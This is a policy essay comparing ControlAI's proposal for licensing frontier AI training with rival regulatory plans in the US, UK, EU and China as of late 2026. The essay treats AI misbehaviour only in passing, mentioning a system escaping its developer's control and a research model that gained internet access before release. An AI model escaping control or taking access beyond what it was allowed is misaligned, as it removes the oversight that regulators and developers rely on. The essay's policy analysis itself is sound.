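ControlAI wants the developer to prove that a model is safe, but this burden of proof becomes a problem where speech is involved. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove its case, may hold up a film only briefly, and must ensure a prompt court decision. Congress could keep ControlAI's rule for training runs and data centres, and follow *Freedman* for any restriction on publishing.

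ControlAI has an advantage over officials who stretch existing powers, because it asks for a statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. If courts apply the doctrine to AI, only a clear statute will last, according to the article in War on the Rocks. The statute would need to be especially clear about the board's power to lower thresholds, since each cut could bring in companies that Congress didn't intend to regulate.

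### China and the limits of independence

*A Narrow Path* calls for every national regulator to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". A participant in a 2025 red-teaming exercise that ControlAI co-hosted judged this requirement unrealistic for China. The participant cited failed attempts at independent regulation of the power sector in the early 2000s, and AI regulators who enforce the rules in bursts that follow state or Party priorities.

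The critic also cites the payments company Ant Group. In 2020, the Chinese authorities halted its share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. The case is good evidence that politics drives Chinese regulation, but it also suggests that a regulator without independence can be extremely powerful when the leadership wants it to be. An AI treaty would require the regulator to act when the leadership did not want it to.

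Local enforcement may be a bigger weakness, because local officials do much of the day-to-day work and their superiors reward them for growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. AI companies and data centres also bring money and prestige, so local officials might delay an inspection or help a favoured company get round the licensing thresholds.

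Even a diligent regulator cannot stop its own government from abandoning a treaty. The critic expects China to have less reason to comply as it learns to make its own advanced chips, and thinks the United States, as the current leader, may have little reason to sign. The plan leaves defection by states to Phase 1, but the critic would address it from the start, with sanctions for countries that leave and benefits, such as access to chips, for those that stay.

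The critic proposes asking China for competence and verification instead of independence, as in civil nuclear power. China's nuclear authorities sit within Party-led ministries, yet they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This request is more realistic, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil facilities to offer for inspection. An AI treaty would have to cover the data centres that a government might prefer to hide.

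After *Slaughter*, the United States may need the same remedy. Other countries would have little reason to trust the independence of commissioners a president could dismiss, and would want to check American data centres for themselves.

### Should the testers regulate?

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes ControlAI's proposal to turn Britain's AI Security Institute into a regulator. It recommends making the institute an independent technical body that improves the science of testing, promotes international standards and supports outside assessments of developers. The British government has promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to ControlAI, but a statute could make it either a regulator or a technical body.

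There are good reasons to keep licensing and testing separate. A body that has licensed a model may be slow to admit that it missed a problem, which a separate tester can report freely. Combining the two jobs may also affect Britain's international position. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the country as a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts, and other governments may find it easier to share results with a technical institute than with a foreign licensing authority.

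However, companies and ministers can ignore an adviser. The article in War on the Rocks warns that an evaluator without legal authority leaves a government relying on unsuitable emergency tools, which is a fair description of the letter to Anthropic. It warns equally against authority without a credible evaluator. Separate testing and licensing bodies could meet both concerns if the law required the licensing body to consider the tester's findings, but they would have to compete for the same small pool of experts.

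American law adds a reason to separate testing from licensing. *Slaughter* left room for Congress to protect the members of an agency from dismissal if the agency exercises no executive power. A body that only tested models and reported its findings might qualify, although a power to enter a company's data centre without consent could disqualify it. Congress could then forbid the licensing authority to approve a model until the tester had published its report. The president would still control the licensing decision, but could not easily suppress the evidence against it. This argument for separation does not apply in Britain, where Parliament could pass a law protecting the leaders of a combined regulator from dismissal.

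## Other proposals for national regulators and the dispute over licensing

Licensing had support in Washington a year before *A Narrow Path*. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To hold a licence, developers would have to maintain programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements. The framework never became law, and OpenAI no longer calls for licensing.

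### Five alternatives

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the American legislators Sanders and Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes binding federal safety standards, with government examiners to check that developers meet them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would assign examinations to the American testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and let developers decide whether to release their models.

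Ritchie and colleagues propose an independent British regulator that would enforce broad principles on safety, cybersecurity and transparency. The EU AI Act is the only one of the five already in force. Under the Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Is permission needed? | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Training runs above 10^25 FLOP, facilities above 10^17 FLOP/s | Yes, before training | Independent national regulator | Halted projects, lost licences, prosecution, dissolution of the company |
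| Sanders and Casar | Anyone developing advanced AI | All development stops until the agency can review models; its rules would settle the rest | Cabinet-level agency with expert advisers | "Corporate death penalty", up to 20 years in prison |
| ARI | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 FLOP that spent $100 million on training in the past year | No, but developers must meet federal standards | Federal regulator, with courts reviewing emergency orders | Penalties, halts and recalls |
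| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | No, but CAISI must test a model before public release | The developer | Unspecified consequences for breaking safety, reporting and transparency duties |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Systems trained with roughly 10^26 FLOP or more | No | Independent regulator, advised by the AI Security Institute | Unspecified enforcement action |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | No, but developers must notify the Commission | AI Office | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |

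### Before training or before release

*A Narrow Path* is the only one of the six that clearly makes permission before training a permanent rule. The main attraction of waiting until release is that there is a finished model to test. *Certified Safe* gets round this by spreading the decision over several stages, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for new aircraft:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model and estimates how its capabilities will progress. The regulator checks the agreed safety and security measures.
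2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that it does.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out how the developer may deploy it.

At the first stage, the regulator has to be satisfied that the developer can protect the model from theft and monitor its training, but doesn't have to predict that the model will be safe. ControlAI could use this division between stages, but someone would still have to do the hardest work, which is to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model and invent reliable experiments for each. *Certified Safe* counts both tasks among the main obstacles.

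Checks at public release can also come too late, because companies use their models internally first. ARI treats internal use as deployment and argues that models used only inside a company can already reach dangerous capability thresholds. OpenAI would require CAISI's test only before public release, although outside assessors would periodically review the models companies use internally.

American law gives another reason to decide early. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company refused permission to release a model may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, whereas a refusal before training would only stop a plan.

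The proposals also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under a licensing law, a developer cannot train a model until the regulator approves its application. OpenAI would let a company release its model if CAISI missed a statutory deadline. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Cutting the regulator's staff would therefore slow the industry under ControlAI's plan, but under OpenAI's it would let companies release models without scrutiny.

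American drug law began closer to OpenAI's model. Congress passed the 1938 drug safety act after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, but the act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object to a new drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended this period to 180 days and required clinical trials after the thalidomide disaster.

### Who falls under the rules

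ARI and Ritchie and colleagues both suggest a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times ControlAI's, to confine their rules to a few companies. This already looks too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute. Ritchie and colleagues also suggest covering any system within a factor of ten of the largest one. That threshold would keep pace with the largest models, but as it rose, a model could drop out of the rules without becoming any less dangerous.

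Ritchie and colleagues favour restraint because Britain is a small market, and companies may leave it if the rules demand much more than they already do. They therefore want to build on the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. A British training licence would be riskier unless larger markets adopted one too.

Sanders and Casar go furthest. Their bill would ban AI that surpasses humans, as ControlAI proposes, and also systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that this would outlaw existing systems, which is a plausible reading. The bill's cabinet-level agency would be less independent than ControlAI's commission, though *Trump v. Slaughter* has narrowed the difference.

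### Can anyone enforce a licence?

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that malicious developers will train without a licence, and that catching them gets harder as training gets cheaper. Their example is Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which took 384 chips and two months to train, at a cost they estimate at less than $1 million. They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most, and that after that only draconian surveillance could enforce it.

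Under ControlAI's proposal, the site that trained Falcon would have barely met the threshold for a compute licence, since the rated speed of its chips adds up to about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of that speed, the training run took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold for a training licence. Failing to regulate Falcon would have mattered little, because it was well behind the best models of 2023. But a developer with the same chips could train a much better model today.

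*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether approval regulation suits frontier AI. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This works for medicines partly because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can observe the trials, and knows roughly which harms to look for. Frontier AI is a poor fit in several ways. For example, other companies can modify a model after its release, and nobody has a full list of what might go wrong.

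Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about enforcement, though. A frontier training run needs so much hardware that the company supplying the computing power may notice it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. This is a good reply for frontier models, but it doesn't help with the cheaper models that follow a few years later. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is therefore much more serious for a plan that has to work for twenty years than for one meant to give governments an early look at new dangers.

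In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for putting most defences downstream of the model. Email filters, for example, can catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Howard makes a similar case for biology in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

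Downstream defences are worth having with or without a licence, but they can replace one only to the extent that defenders can keep up with attackers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that someone who makes a weak virus can try again, while a vaccine that doesn't protect people immediately leaves them in serious trouble. Some harms also come from the model itself, such as a system escaping its developer's control, which an email filter does not address.

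### Would licensing concentrate power?

Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, is more worried about a licensing regime that works. He argues that no one can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can build a computer that criminals cannot misuse. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore let the public use powerful models only through restricted services. People at the licensed companies would keep full access and could use it to build the next model faster than anyone else.

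As the gap widens, anyone who wants power has a reason to steal a model, get a job at one of the companies or win influence over the licensing board. Howard thinks such a board could become "the most powerful group in the world". He would instead regulate how people use AI, require disclosure when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models so that many more people can find and counter threats.

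Kapoor and Narayanan share the worry about concentration, and add that a security flaw in one dominant model could affect thousands of applications. The worry about concentration is in tension with their claim that nobody could enforce a licence, since a rule that everyone can evade will not protect incumbents. Licensing could still increase concentration and be evaded if it stopped law-abiding start-ups but missed developers who hid.

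The best reply to Howard is that power over AI is already concentrated. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, it decided which businesses would get early access to prepare their defences. The British institute examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in the plan, as Ritchie complains. A regulator that answered to Parliament would at least give voters some influence over such decisions. It would not give them the model itself, as Howard wants, but an open release could not be undone if attackers turned out to benefit more than defenders.

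The proposals Howard criticised would also let a few licensed companies keep building stronger models. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit superintelligence and cap training runs, so licensed companies could not extend their lead indefinitely. His objection would fully apply, however, if a government exempted its own laboratories from these limits.

Part of Howard's argument was that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim has become harder to defend since OpenAI's research model gained internet access before any release. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI also differs from medicine because thieves can copy an unreleased model, whereas an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize it.

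The statute should still address his warning about the board. ARI would end its system after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and would restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. ControlAI's briefs contain neither safeguard. An automatic end date would fit badly with a twenty-year plan, but restricting job moves would hardly interfere with it.

### Private certifiers instead of a regulator

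Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that frontier developers need oversight but doubts that a central regulator can provide it well. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

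Besides capture by AI companies, Ball worries about lobbying by groups that may lose business to AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. They might demand, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI work that competes with their own. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

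ControlAI could reduce this risk by limiting the regulator to catastrophic dangers. But its application licence requires developers to declare a purpose and a sector, and a threatened profession would want to intervene at that point.

Ball also expects a government agency to be short of money and slow to adopt the AI tools it would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, has lacked funds and relied on outdated computer systems even though both parties support its work. Ball's concern is hard to dismiss. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

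Private bodies might hire staff and make purchases faster, but a voluntary system cannot stop a developer that refuses to join. Ball accepts this limit because he aims for "a modicum of order" and considers absolute control of AI development unachievable. It is unacceptable to anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence, since the company most determined to build it could give up the legal protection and continue.

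Carpenter and Ezell also describe how a regulator's power to refuse approval leads firms to test more than they otherwise would and to try to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will also judge their next product. A developer that can choose among certifiers has less reason to worry about any one certifier's opinion, although Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

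A regulator has less leverage over a company after approving its product. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator would do better to require the important tests before approval, or to grant licences that expire.

ARI would combine government examination with private verification, with the government in charge. Because no healthy market in private verification exists yet, government examiners would start alone. Accredited private verifiers could join them later in areas where the regulator found enough capacity. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one developer's fees. Only the government could impose penalties or judge whether the standards were adequate. ControlAI could adopt this arrangement for testing and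 still leave licensing decisions to the public regulator.

### Policy at the end of 2026

No country appears to have adopted a licence for training frontier models. China has something closer to a licence for release. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public, but they do not need that approval to train a model.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, created a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

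Trump's order includes a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. The clause rules out using the order as the basis for a licence, but Congress could create one. The Commerce Department still used its export powers against Anthropic later that month, and the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

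Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, and it has not become law. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. If their bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Other legislators have moved towards letting the government block individual models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would allow this and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that by 4 December there were three more proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator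 in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to ControlAI's request because it would require developers to get approval for each advanced model. But they would need approval before release rather than before training, and the regulator would be in the department where ControlAI would rather not put it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This is closer to Ball's proposal for private oversight, which would have been voluntary.

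In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

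Ritchie had urged a Burnham government to do the opposite, regulating first and negotiating later. Britain would then learn what works and have more to offer in the negotiation, and it would not have to wait for Washington or Beijing to agree.
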